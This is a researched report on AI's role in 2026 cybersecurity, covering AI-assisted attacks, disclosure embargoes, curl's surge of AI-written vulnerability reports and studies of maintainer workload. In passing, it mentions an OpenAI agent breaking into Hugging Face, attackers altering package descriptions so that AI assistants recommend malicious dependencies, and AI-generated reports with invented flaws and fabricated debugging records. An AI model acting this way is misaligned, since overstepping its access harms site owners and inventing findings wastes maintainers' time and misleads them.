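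Victims sometimes pay for the AI as well. Google found that criminals were running AI systems on companies' cloud accounts, and Matthews reports that some victims were billed more than $100,000 in a day. The total reached $1 million in the worst cases.

### Warnings from Britain, the United States and Japan

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Many of the attackers used cheap open models or bought access to commercial ones from illicit resellers. The agency found that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, though it saw nothing new in the attacks themselves.

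The FBI issued an alert on 13 November about ARTEX, an open-source security-testing tool. Markovic reports that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

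According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches may have involved AI.

These warnings make it likely that attacks increased, but they don't measure AI's effect. One break-in at a shared supplier can lead each of its customers to file a report, so 830 reports could come from far fewer attacks. Companies may also have searched harder for intruders. The PHP alarm in late October, for example, probably led many server owners to check their systems, and some would have found old break-ins.

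Knowing how many attackers used AI would not be enough to work out how many attacks it added either. Suppose attacks rise from 100 a month to 180, and the attackers use AI in 150 of the 180. AI could have added anywhere from 0 to 150 attacks. If all 150 would have happened anyway, the increase of 80 has some other cause. If none of them would have, attacks would have fallen to 30 without AI. When a gang uses AI to write in an hour what its programmer could have written in a day, the attack is AI-assisted, but without AI it might have happened just a day later.

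### Can embargoes still work?

Open-source projects struggle to keep a flaw secret during an embargo because they often discuss and test changes in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn these clues into working exploits, which makes embargoes less effective.

The argument is strongest when it concerns the effort needed to investigate code changes. Most odd-looking changes to a program have nothing to do with security, and few experts would spend days investigating each one in case it did. If an AI agent can check hundreds of them with little effort, a clue that was once safe to leave in public may no longer be safe.

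The PaperCut researchers and exploit_agent worked from flaws that the software's developers had already disclosed or patched, so their results mostly show how little time owners have after an embargo ends. The PHP leak gave an AI almost no technical information to work with. Log4Shell may be a better example of early exposure, since the public trial version of its patch may have given the flaw away, even without today's AI.

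Madhavapeddy wants projects to prepare patches and release them faster. A shorter embargo leaves less time for a leak or for an attacker to find the same flaw, but developers would have to test more quickly, and a hurried patch may be incomplete, as Log4j's was. Hosting companies and Linux distributors would also have less time to prepare than they did during the PHP embargo.

Projects could instead give attackers fewer hints by preparing security patches privately and describing them vaguely until the release. Fewer people could then check the work, which is a loss for a project with few reviewers. This secrecy would also help only until the release, when anyone can study the patch. After that, an owner's safety depends on installing the patch quickly or having some other protection.

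The National Cyber Security Centre is more reassuring, saying that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had observed. John Hultquist of Google told Matthews that attackers were "still going after known, unfixed issues". If they are right, most victims have more to gain from prompt patching than from a better embargo. Madhavapeddy's argument is compatible with this, because it concerns the smaller number of attacks that could come before a patch.

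Good practice has become more demanding, however. A firm that installed patches once a month would have been too late for the PaperCut campaign, which began four days after disclosure. Bystanders also often depend on others to follow good practice.

### A prediction for 2026

At the start of 2026, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), predicted a major AI-driven attack on open-source infrastructure. Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* reports that the attack had not happened by the time of a later conference, where Robinson said he still expected it before the end of the year. He argued that AI models were improving quickly and attackers had plenty of resources, while maintainers were overwhelmed. He had also seen groups of fake accounts endorsing bad patches in other projects, much as strangers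 had pressed for Jia Tan's work on xz, and AI makes such accounts easy to create.

Large attacks have continued since. A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised software on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub and sold what it stole or shared it with extortion gangs, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). In March, TeamPCP poisoned LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting programs to AI models. ITPro reports that the group also altered the descriptions of open-source packages so that AI assistants would recommend malicious dependencies to programmers. The ChainDrop worm followed in August.

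Whether these attacks fulfil the prediction depends on what "AI-driven" means. If the term covers attacks that abuse programmers' AI tools, as TeamPCP and ChainDrop both did, Robinson was right by the summer. But the published evidence does not show that AI planned or ran either attack, and the npm worms of 2025 had already spread widely in a similar way. The systems that acted with little human direction, such as exploit_agent, targeted websites and credentials, not the registries and projects that supply open-source software.

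The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent comes closer in that AI carried out the attack and the site hosts much open AI software. But no criminal was behind it, and Robinson had warned of well-resourced attackers. On the stricter reading, his prediction had not come true by early December 2026, as far as anyone has publicly established. That is only weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, since the xz backdoor went unnoticed for five weeks and the SolarWinds one for months.

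### What a fair comparison would require

To measure AI's effect, researchers would have to estimate how many of the same attacks would have happened without it. They could start by comparing flaws from before and after capable AI models became available, choosing ones that exposed a similar number of systems and were similarly hard to exploit. They would also have to consider whether somebody had published a working exploit, and the cPanel flaw would be a poor test for that reason.

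The researchers would also have to follow every flaw, including those nobody attacked, for the same period, perhaps 90 days. This would remove the bias that makes recent attacks look faster. They would need to use the same network of decoys throughout and count confirmed break-ins as well as attempts. To find out whether attacks had become less selective, they would need to know who the victims were, and especially whether more of them were small organisations that attackers would once have ignored.

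An experiment could measure speed more directly by having two similar teams try to build an exploit for the same patched flaw in a closed laboratory, with only one team using AI. But a faster exploit does not always mean more victims, because that depends on how quickly owners patch. Suppose AI cuts the time needed from ten days to one, and 20% of owners patch within a day and 60% within ten. The attackers can then reach 80% of the systems instead of 40%. But the nine days would have made no difference to the React servers that were still unpatched after eleven months.

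A world without AI would also lack the patches for flaws that AI has found. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), chief operating officer of Google Cloud, expects AI to eventually make software much harder to attack, but sees a dangerous period while defenders repair existing software. If so, a comparison based on 2026 alone could make AI look more harmful than one covering a decade. Google has an interest in this forecast because it sells security products that use AI, but Mozilla's hundreds of Firefox fixes lend the forecast some support.

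Researchers may also struggle to find attackers who don't use AI for comparison, since Hultquist assumes that all attackers now use it. They would have to look instead at how much each attacker relied on AI and for which tasks. For that, they would need records like the transcripts from the Bissa scanner server.

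## curl, 2024–2026: one project's AI-written security reports

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Other software does the same job through its library, libcurl, and phones, cars, televisions and medical devices all contain copies. Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish programmer who founded curl, puts the number of installations at roughly thirty billion, although most users of libcurl never tell the project.

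No company owns curl. Stenberg has worked on it full time since 2019, funded by companies that pay for support, and has described its security reports in detail in blog posts and weekly emails. These posts and emails document two problems. In 2024 and 2025, AI helped people send convincing reports of flaws that did not exist. From about March 2026, it helped them send far more reports, most of which were accurate.

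*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the project handles a security report. The report arrives privately, usually through HackerOne, a website that manages vulnerability reports for many organisations. Someone on the security team, which then had seven members, normally replies within an hour. Several members check the claim, which takes hours to days. If the flaw is real, they agree on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) with the person who reported it, and write a patch and a public advisory.

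### What it takes to refute an invented report

In April 2019 curl began paying bounties for reports of real vulnerabilities. By January 2024 it had received 415 reports, of which 64 (15%) described vulnerabilities and 77 described ordinary bugs. Most of the rest were easy to dismiss.

A report from 28 December 2023 was harder to dismiss. It described a memory flaw in good English and proposed a fix, and the sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw, then asked where it was. The replies contained more invented details, and he closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written them but could not be sure.

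A maintainer can confirm many real flaws by running a demonstration and watching the program fail. Before rejecting a false report, the maintainer has to rule out that it is a poor explanation of a real flaw. This takes longer when the report is well written, because the maintainer can no longer recognize a careless report by its clumsy writing. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides, analyzes a report in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugging record was made up.

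Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF suggested in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that each report takes a maintainer two to eight hours. In the week before Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 20 December 2025, curl received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none. At Robinson's rate, they would have taken between 24 and 96 hours. Some junk reports take only minutes to reject, so the lower figure may be more accurate, but Stenberg felt he had done nothing but handle reports all week.

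The share of reports that curl confirmed fell from over 15% to below 5% in 2025, largely because false reports increased so much. The total number of reports more than doubled, to three or four a week. As a rough illustration, 80 reports a year at 15% would contain 12 real vulnerabilities and 68 reports to reject, while 180 at 5% would contain 9 real vulnerabilities and 171 reports to reject.

AI also found real flaws that year. In October 2025 the team finished checking 809 possible problems from the AI tools of two security companies, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had fixed about 15% of them, according to Stenberg's email of 17 October. By mid-December, AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. The 5% figure therefore reflects the people submitting reports more than what AI could find in the code.

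### The end of the bounty

Published dates for the end of the bounty differ because the project announced it in stages and changed its reporting system several times afterwards:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 14 January | Stenberg proposes ending the bounty, and news sites report it |
| 31 January | Last day of the bounty |
| 1 February | Reports move from HackerOne to GitHub |
| 1 March | Reports return to HackerOne, still without rewards |
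| 1 July to 3 August | The project accepts no vulnerability reports |
| 26 October | Reports of low and medium severity move to GitHub, where anyone can read them |

The curl project accepted reports on GitHub throughout February, although Axios describes the month as a hiatus. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* omitted the return to HackerOne until a correction in May. Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake. Among other problems, GitHub emailed the full text of secret reports and gave the team no way to publish false ones or label them as junk.

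The bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by the time Stenberg ended it to remove the incentive to invent flaws. But money can't fully explain the junk reports, because HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby and Node, had stayed roughly flat while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg does not know why curl fared worse.

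The number of reports dropped in February but was soon higher than ever. Junk reports largely disappeared in March, which could be due to the lack of a reward, better AI models or both. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had also started getting more and better reports. It is unlikely that all these projects dropped a bounty that spring, so better models probably explain much of the change. But GitHub, which runs its own bounty programme, was still complaining in May about large numbers of reports that showed no real security impact, so rewards may still attract poor reports.

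### More reports, and mostly accurate ones

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | Fewer than two | Three or four | More than seven (May) |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | About 15% | Under 5% | 15–16% (April) |
| Invented reports | Increasing from mid-year | Common | Almost none since spring |

The average interval between reports fell from about two days in 2025 to 20 hours in April 2026. The pace has been uneven since then. For several days in October, curl received about ten reports a day, or one every two and a half hours, according to Stenberg's email of 24 October 2026. It received eight reports in one week of November, none of which was a vulnerability.

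By October, Stenberg considered invented reports "practically gone" (*ignore the slop*, 2026). He objected to calling the new reports slop because they were typically correct. About 43% of the reports earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs. If the April rate for vulnerabilities held, roughly 40% described neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Stenberg's posts suggest that many of these concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described, or described unclearly.

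### Why a good report can take longer

A competent report often includes a small program that makes curl misbehave. The team then has to decide whether the misbehaviour could harm anyone, and Stenberg finds that AI is still bad at judging this. AI tools try combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use, then report the result as a security flaw.

A batch from Anthropic shows how much sorting this leaves. The project had asked to join OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking important open-source software, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the team's verdicts:

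- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were ordinary bugs;
- 3 were not bugs at all;
- 1 was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

So 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing, and the team could not discard the batch as junk. Eleven of the bugs were still waiting two weeks later. The 11% confirmation rate isn't strictly comparable with earlier rates, because the team had begun to set a higher bar for calling something a vulnerability.

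Writing the fix is usually quick once the team understands the problem. But for each confirmed vulnerability, somebody also has to write an advisory and work out which versions contain it. After the October release, Stenberg also applied 55 patches across three older versions for paying customers.

Rejecting a report can take months. One person wanted a CVE number for a bug that the team considered too unlikely to matter, and appealed to MITRE, the non-profit organisation that oversees such disputes. MITRE asked the curl team for its reasons three times between February and June before agreeing with the team. Stenberg argues that unnecessary CVEs also waste other people's time, since each one makes security teams around the world check and update their copies of curl.

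### Duplicates and missing fixes

Many people run similar AI tools on the same public code, so they find the same flaws. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of such duplicates on the kernel's security mailing list, according to Help Net Security. While reports are private, a researcher can't check whether somebody else has already reported the same flaw. Publishing a fix also brings new reports, because researchers have their AI tools search nearby code for similar mistakes. As with the PHP flaws, duplicates are a reason to patch quickly, since an attacker could find the same flaw next.

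Few reports include a usable fix. A researcher can find a flaw with little knowledge of curl, but a good patch has to suit the rest of the code and work on many kinds of computer. Recognition also tends to go to the finder. Stenberg complained in January that some people argued at great length that their discovery was important but made no effort to fix the flaw.

AI can draft patches, and several of Anthropic's reports included one. Some of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix. Aisle has done more of the repair work itself. In September it reported 160 ordinary bugs to curl, many with patches. By then, its employee Joshua Rogers ranked fourth among curl's contributors by number of code changes in 2026.

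### A month off and a more public process

In May Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and that his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time. In June he apologised to other contributors for not reviewing their changes. The project then refused all vulnerability reports during July, except those from customers with support contracts.

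The maintainers returned from the pause rested. They had feared a backlog, but only seven reports arrived in the first week of August. By mid-September, however, the team was again confirming dozens of vulnerabilities. Stenberg did not know whether the pause had given attackers an advantage, but said he would be surprised if it had. The pause did carry some risk for users, because any flaw that a researcher would have reported in July stayed unpatched for longer.

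The October surge led to the more public process, which in effect gives up the embargo for minor flaws so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) admits in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that attackers can now read about these flaws before most users have a patch. curl still keeps high and critical flaws secret.

Volunteers began picking up the public reports and sending fixes, many with AI's help. By 21 November, curl had accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record. Reviewing their work takes up more of Stenberg's time, and in October the project limited each contributor to two open proposals. In early December, Anthropic sent 25 more findings, which the team put off until after its next release.

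### Real flaws removed

By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as the 87 its bug bounty had produced in nearly seven years. Most were minor, and Stenberg doubts that some would ever have affected a real user.

At least one report was serious. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw, found with OSS Scanner, that could let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading data to it. The attack depended on so many conditions that a crash was more likely, but the flaw was curl's first of high severity since October 2023. The team brought its next release forward by two weeks and published 24 vulnerabilities on 14 October.

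The project uses AI analysis itself. By May, tools including Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year. Automated reviewers also check proposed changes alongside human reviewers and catch some bugs before release.

A scan that finds no vulnerabilities is weak evidence that none are left. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one, and Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. On 24 August he wrote that neither Mythos nor Codex Security could find anything more. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that Aisle's system then found six vulnerabilities within days. Fort co-founded Aisle and has an interest in the comparison, but curl published the flaws. Anthropic reported the high-severity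 flaw two weeks later.

As with Log4j, some computer owners have to wait for a supplier to pass on the fix. IT staff at a large American power company once asked Stenberg to update a vulnerable copy of libcurl on their Windows computers, but only the vendor whose application had installed it could safely replace it.

### How typical is curl?

curl's code has been through five external audits and years of automated testing. AI tools would probably find more serious flaws in a project that had received less attention. Such a project may also have no full-time maintainer and no security team to share the work, so even one report a day could overwhelm it. On the other hand, curl received unusually many junk reports in 2025, and other projects may have had an easier time.

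The percentages also depend on the curl team's judgement of what counts as a vulnerability, which became stricter in 2026. Outsiders can check many of those decisions because the project publishes its closed reports, including the false ones. The PHP team's confirmation rate seems similar. It had 15 CVEs and more than 100 fruitless reports, a rate of at most 13% if each CVE came from one report. But curl and PHP are famous projects that attract researchers, so they tell us little about how many reports the maintainer of an obscure library receives.

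## Studies of how many reports maintainers can handle

Four studies published in 2026 cover many more projects than curl alone, but most of the items they count are not security reports. Open-source projects receive proposed code changes and ordinary bug reports in public, where researchers can download them in huge numbers. Security reports usually arrive privately, and the best evidence about them is still what maintainers have written, especially those at Linux and Log4j. Maintainers can usually ignore a poor code change without harm, but a security report they ignore might describe a flaw that attackers can use.

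### Code contributions

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which a maintainer reviews and then merges or rejects. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, tested the common complaint that AI has swamped projects with poor pull requests. Their title compares the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a server so many requests that it can't answer the genuine ones.

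Researchers collected 1.2 million pull requests and 822,000 issues (public bug reports and requests) from 294 popular projects between 2023 and 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly pattern of 2023 and 2024 and projected it into 2025 to estimate what would have happened without a surge in AI use. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests than projected, or about 520 extra a week. The share that maintainers merged was about 1% lower than projected overall, but 18% lower for people who contributed to a project only once.

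The 520 extra pull requests a week average fewer than two for each of the 294 projects, though some projects had much larger increases. Kibana, Elastic's data-display tool, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

Repeat contributors sent about 497 of the 520 extra pull requests, although many people picture strangers flooding projects with AI-written code. One-time contributors sent about 25 more a week across the whole sample, or one extra per project every twelve weeks. Their merge rate fell, which suggests that their work got worse or that maintainers lost patience with it.

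These estimates are rough. Afroz and colleagues could not see who used AI, and they had no comparison group, so anything else that changed in 2025 could have contributed. They chose 2025 because that was when complaints became common. As a check, they ran the model as if the surge had begun in January 2024. It correctly showed no effect on pull requests but showed a false one on issues, so the results for issues are unreliable. The merge rates are also somewhat inconsistent, because the overall rate fell by less than the rate for either one-time contributors or everyone else. The sample came from a directory of projects that invite newcomers.

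The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026) is based on a survey that asked people for their own estimates. According to Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026), the 234 respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low quality or AI-generated. The estimate was close to a third for projects with more than 50 contributors. Respondents from large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern, while respondents from smaller projects worried most about code quality.

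"Low quality or AI-generated" combines two different things, because AI-written code can be good. The respondents were estimating, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more willing to complete the questionnaire, which took 15 to 20 minutes according to the Linux Foundation. The survey had only 234 respondents, so the figure for large projects may come from a fairly small group. Rudra (2026) notes in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that Red Hat paid for the survey.

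The survey is hard to reconcile with the measured increase in 2025. If a quarter of today's pull requests were worthless and came on top of the usual ones, projects would be receiving a third more than usual, but Afroz and colleagues found an increase of 6.8%. Submissions may have grown quickly in 2026, much of the AI slop may have replaced poor code that people used to write by hand, or maintainers may overestimate the amount of slop because bad submissions are memorable.

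### Public bug reports

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports opened between January 2024 and September 2026 in 101 open-source projects. The projects were the Linux kernel and 100 others drawn at random from 376 popular ones. A language model classified each report and the maintainers' replies, a second model repeated the classification, and three people settled the disagreements.

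They found signs of AI in 3,000 reports. The share of reports with such signs rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while the total number of reports stayed fairly stable. On these public trackers, AI changed how people found bugs and wrote reports more than how many reports arrived. In most of the 3,000, a person had run into the bug and AI helped explain it or suggest a fix. In 396 cases AI had found the bug, usually by reading the code, and maintainers treated those reports quite differently.

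| | AI found the bug | A person found it, with AI help | No known AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 396 | 2,508 | 117,918 |
| Reports with nearly all the needed information | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Confirmed by maintainers | 26% | 32% | 29% |
| No clear verdict | 62% | 47% | 43% |
| Maintainer actions in the first 30 days | 0.93 | 2.18 | 2.00 |

An "action" is a step such as asking for details, running a test or proposing a fix. The table leaves out 96 reports that maintainers only suspected were AI-written.

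Reports of AI-found bugs were the most complete but received the least attention. The gap in attention remained when Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and the same three months. Of 160 reports of AI-found bugs closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict and 71 had no comments at all. Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers see little reason to investigate a possible fault in the code when no user has complained of it. Maintainers may also have fixed some of these bugs without saying so, or a project's software may have closed old reports automatically.

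When maintainers reached a verdict, AI-found bugs were about as likely to be real as other bugs reported in the same project and period. The confirmation rate in the table is low mostly because so many reports never received a verdict.

Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproducers (small programs or instructions that make a bug appear) identified as AI-generated, or 23.53%, compared with 5.14% of the others. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the AI-generated group runs from about 12% to 40%. Its rejection rate is therefore probably higher than that of other reproducers, but the exact figure is unreliable. Maintainers also used 13 of the 34, or 38%, compared with 27% of the others, although that difference could be chance.

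A bad reproducer can waste more time than a bad description, since a maintainer has to run it to discover that it doesn't work. A good reproducer saves time. The odds that maintainers confirmed a report were 2.25 times as high when the reporter had used AI to reproduce or test the bug, but using AI to write the report made no significant difference.

Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 reports on AI-found bugs, after checking every reproducer. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and had not settled the other 14. This 70% confirmation rate isn't quite comparable with the 26% in the table, because Liu and colleagues had found their bugs by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks it. Most of the other AI-found bugs came from reading code, which doesn't necessarily produce a failure.

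The study probably undercounts AI-assisted reports, because many reporters don't mention using AI. It left out projects with more than 4,000 issues, which would exclude some of the projects that receive the most reports. It used only public trackers, so it doesn't cover reports sent to a private security address.

### What the Linux and Log4j maintainers have said

Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's private security list, described the growth in reports to the list in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in April. About two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. Over the next year this rose to perhaps ten a week, and all of the increase was AI slop. From the start of 2026, the list received five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. The team also began to see duplicate reports every day, which had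 never happened before.

A correct report may still not belong on the security list. Tarreau (2026), in new instructions for reporting kernel bugs (*Documentation*), wrote that most bugs sent to the security team were ordinary ones that the sender had wrongly classed as security problems. Tarreau also wrote that overloaded maintainers are "sometimes forced to ignore such reports" because the reports are poor or inaccurate. This is one of the few direct statements that reports to a major project's security team are ignored.

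In May, Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", mainly because of duplicate reports (GamingOnLinux, 2026). According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, he complained that people spent all their time forwarding reports or explaining that somebody had fixed the bug weeks earlier. The kernel's new rules direct many AI-found bugs away from the private list. There is little point in keeping a bug secret if several researchers find it on the same day.

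Log4j had the more familiar problem of bad reports. Piotr Karwasz, one of its maintainers, described it in *Addressing AI-slop in security reports* in February 2026. The project's bounty programme had received 32 reports in the 17 months to November 2025, which led to three published vulnerabilities. It then received 50 in the next three months, about nine times the previous rate. Karwasz thought perhaps one in twenty described even a minor legitimate issue.

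Users had noticed that public work on Log4j had slowed since December, and Karwasz explained that the volunteers were busy with security reports. This directly harms users even if every report is false, because the volunteers have less time for ordinary repairs and improvements. Karwasz proposed quickly sorting reports into serious and questionable ones and letting the questionable ones wait for weeks or months if necessary. He planned to spend no more than 20% of his Log4j time on them.

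Both accounts come from people who do the work, and both give counts. But they are also arguments for new rules, written when the problem was most irritating, and maintainers who receive few reports have little reason to post about it.

### Working out the hours

Christopher Robinson's estimate of two to eight hours per report makes it possible to turn Tarreau's counts into working time:

| Kernel security list | Reports per week | Hours per week |
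|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | 2–3 | 4–24 |
| The following year | About 10 | 20–80 |
| Early 2026, at five a day | 35 | 70–280 |
| Early 2026, at ten a day | 70 | 140–560 |

In 2024 one person could have done this work part-time. At five reports a day, it would take two to seven people working 40 hours a week.

However, the two inputs come from different sources. Robinson estimated how much time AI-written reports take open-source maintainers in general, and nobody has published how long kernel developers spend on theirs. The security team also forwards many reports to the developers responsible for a particular part of Linux, which spreads the hours across many people. A maintainer may recognise a duplicate in minutes, while a serious flaw can take far more than eight hours, including the time to write and test a patch.

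Log4j's 50 reports would have taken 100 to 400 hours over the three months. Since only one report in twenty described a legitimate issue, the volunteers would have spent 40 to 160 hours for each legitimate issue, and most of those issues were minor. A volunteer who gives Log4j ten hours a week (an assumed figure) would have two hours for security reports under Karwasz's limit. At Robinson's fastest rate, that is enough for one report a week, but nearly four were arriving each week.

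If reports arrive at a rate *a* and the team handles them at a lower rate *h*, the backlog after time *t* is

(*a* − *h*)*t*.

A team that has 100 hours a week and needs four hours for each report can handle 25 reports a week. If 35 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 120 after 12 weeks, even though the team handles most of what it receives. If the team takes reports in order, a new one then waits 120 / 25 = 4.8 weeks before anyone looks at it, and the wait gets longer every week.

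The result depends heavily on duplicates. If half of the 35 reports are duplicates that take 15 minutes each, the average time per report falls from four hours to just over two, the team can handle 47 a week, and no backlog forms. Torvalds's complaint suggests that kernel developers can't always dismiss duplicates that quickly, because somebody first has to recognise the bug and find out whether it has a patch.

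Both rates vary in practice. The kernel team raised *h* by adding people. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* reports that each new version of Linux now fixes nearly 2,000 CVEs, most of them minor, up from about 500. This suggests that kernel developers have been handling much more work.

AI can raise *h* too. Zorz reports that three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI tools to help vet contributions. Liu and colleagues found open signs of AI in only 3.4% of maintainers' replies in 2026, and five projects accounted for almost two-thirds of those replies. Much of this use may therefore leave no visible sign. But a tired volunteer probably handles fewer reports in the second year than in the first.

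The arrival rate could also fall. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, quotes Tarreau's suspicion that people are reporting kernel bugs faster than programmers are writing them, so the reports may be using up a large but finite stock of old bugs. If so, the formula would badly overestimate the backlog over several years. Tarreau called this a hope, and it depends partly on how many new bugs AI-written code introduces. Better AI models may also keep finding bugs that earlier ones missed, as happened with curl.

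### Fewer ways to send a report

Projects can reduce the number of reports more easily than they can find experienced reviewers. Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about how they respond to AI contributions and asked 229 other open-source practitioners which of these measures they would be likely to adopt. About 73% favoured stricter automated checks, and 71% favoured closing submissions without reading them if they had obvious warning signs. Only 34% favoured sharing the work of sorting submissions among more people, which Afroz and colleagues note depends on finding contributors with the time and skill.

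Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, studied the rules that projects had published by February 2026. They checked the 800 most popular repositories on GitHub, some of which contain no software, and found explicit rules on AI contributions in 37. They then followed links from those rules to others, which brought the total to 67 projects and communities. Two researchers classified each set independently and resolved their disagreements afterwards:

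- 40 accepted AI-assisted work on conditions, such as disclosing the use of AI and taking responsibility for the result;
- 14 refused AI-generated contributions in principle, often because of doubts about copyright;
- 13 applied their ordinary quality standards however the work was produced.

The boundaries between approaches were not always clear, and 23 of the 67 projects mixed more than one. Because the sample contains only projects that had written rules, the proportions don't describe open source as a whole. In the Linux Foundation survey, 35% of projects had a formal policy allowing AI contributions and about one in ten banned them. That is far more than 37 in 800, perhaps because the survey came later and people from projects with a policy were more interested in answering.

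Some projects have separate rules for security reports. llama.cpp, a program for running language models, accepts only those that include a working demonstration of the flaw. This saves time on invented vulnerabilities, but Yang and colleagues point out that it may also exclude people who have found a real weakness and can't yet prove it. The early PHP2Shell warnings described a real weakness without proof.

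Other organisations have closed or narrowed a reporting channel. curl ended its bounty and later stopped taking reports for a month. Liu and colleagues list programmes that suspended some submissions, including Google's open-source bounty programme in October 2026. CyberScoop reports that GitHub has tightened its definition of a complete report, and quotes a GitHub engineer as saying that some programmes elsewhere had shut down entirely. Help Net Security expects some experienced researchers to retreat to private work and invitation-only bounties.

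Yang and colleagues described these rules but did not test whether they work. A project can easily count how many fewer bad reports it receives, but it has no record of the good reports that people never sent. Good reports to curl increased after it ended its bounty, which is mildly reassuring, but curl has far more researchers looking at it than most projects do.

### Has anyone measured the harm to users?

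A backlog of reports could harm users in three ways. A real flaw may wait in the queue until an attacker finds it too. A researcher who finds a reporting channel closed may give up or publish the flaw before there is a patch. Maintainers may also leave, so that nobody fixes later flaws. All three are plausible, but the evidence for each is incomplete.

The best test of the first is *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models have changed vulnerability research. It found no general slowdown in repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software vendors, gives them 120 days to publish a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its notices, the median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Fixes for Google's Chrome browser became somewhat faster, with a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 compared with 50 in 2020–2023. Fixes for Chrome flaws credited to AI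 took only 16 to 26 days.

This is good evidence that large software companies have coped so far, though it is weaker than it looks. The Zero Day Initiative medians are all just under the 120-day deadline, so they may reflect the deadline more than how busy the companies were. They also include only fixed flaws, so a report that nobody reads would not lengthen them.

*SoK* found that outside maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the reports that researchers sent them in bulk. This low share dates from before language models, so AI did not create the problem. But AI makes bulk reports much easier to produce, and *SoK* concludes that new findings are most likely to exceed the capacity to fix them when they are sent in bulk to outside maintainers. The low repair rate makes this a reasonable inference. Some of the unfixed reports were presumably wrong or trivial, and *SoK* does not link any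 of them to an attack on users.

Sorting reports quickly can also delay fixes for real flaws. Suppose one report in twenty is real, as Karwasz estimated for Log4j, and a hurried maintainer puts a fifth of the real ones in the "questionable" pile. Then one report in a hundred describes a real flaw that may wait for months. At the rate reports arrived in early 2026, Log4j would receive one such report every six months. Most of these flaws would be minor, but a serious one could do widespread damage, as Log4Shell did.

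Closures are documented for the second kind of harm, but nobody has counted the lost reports. No study has compared how many flaws researchers reported before and after a closure while accounting for the rapid improvement in AI models over the same months.

The evidence on maintainers leaving is mostly about exhaustion. It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away* describes a study by Miranda Heath, a psychologist and doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh. Heath reviewed earlier research and 57 items from open-source communities, and interviewed seven developers, some of whom had burned out. Seven interviews can explain why people burn out, but they can't show how many leave. The Linux Foundation survey measured worry about burnout, but a worried maintainer may carry on for years.

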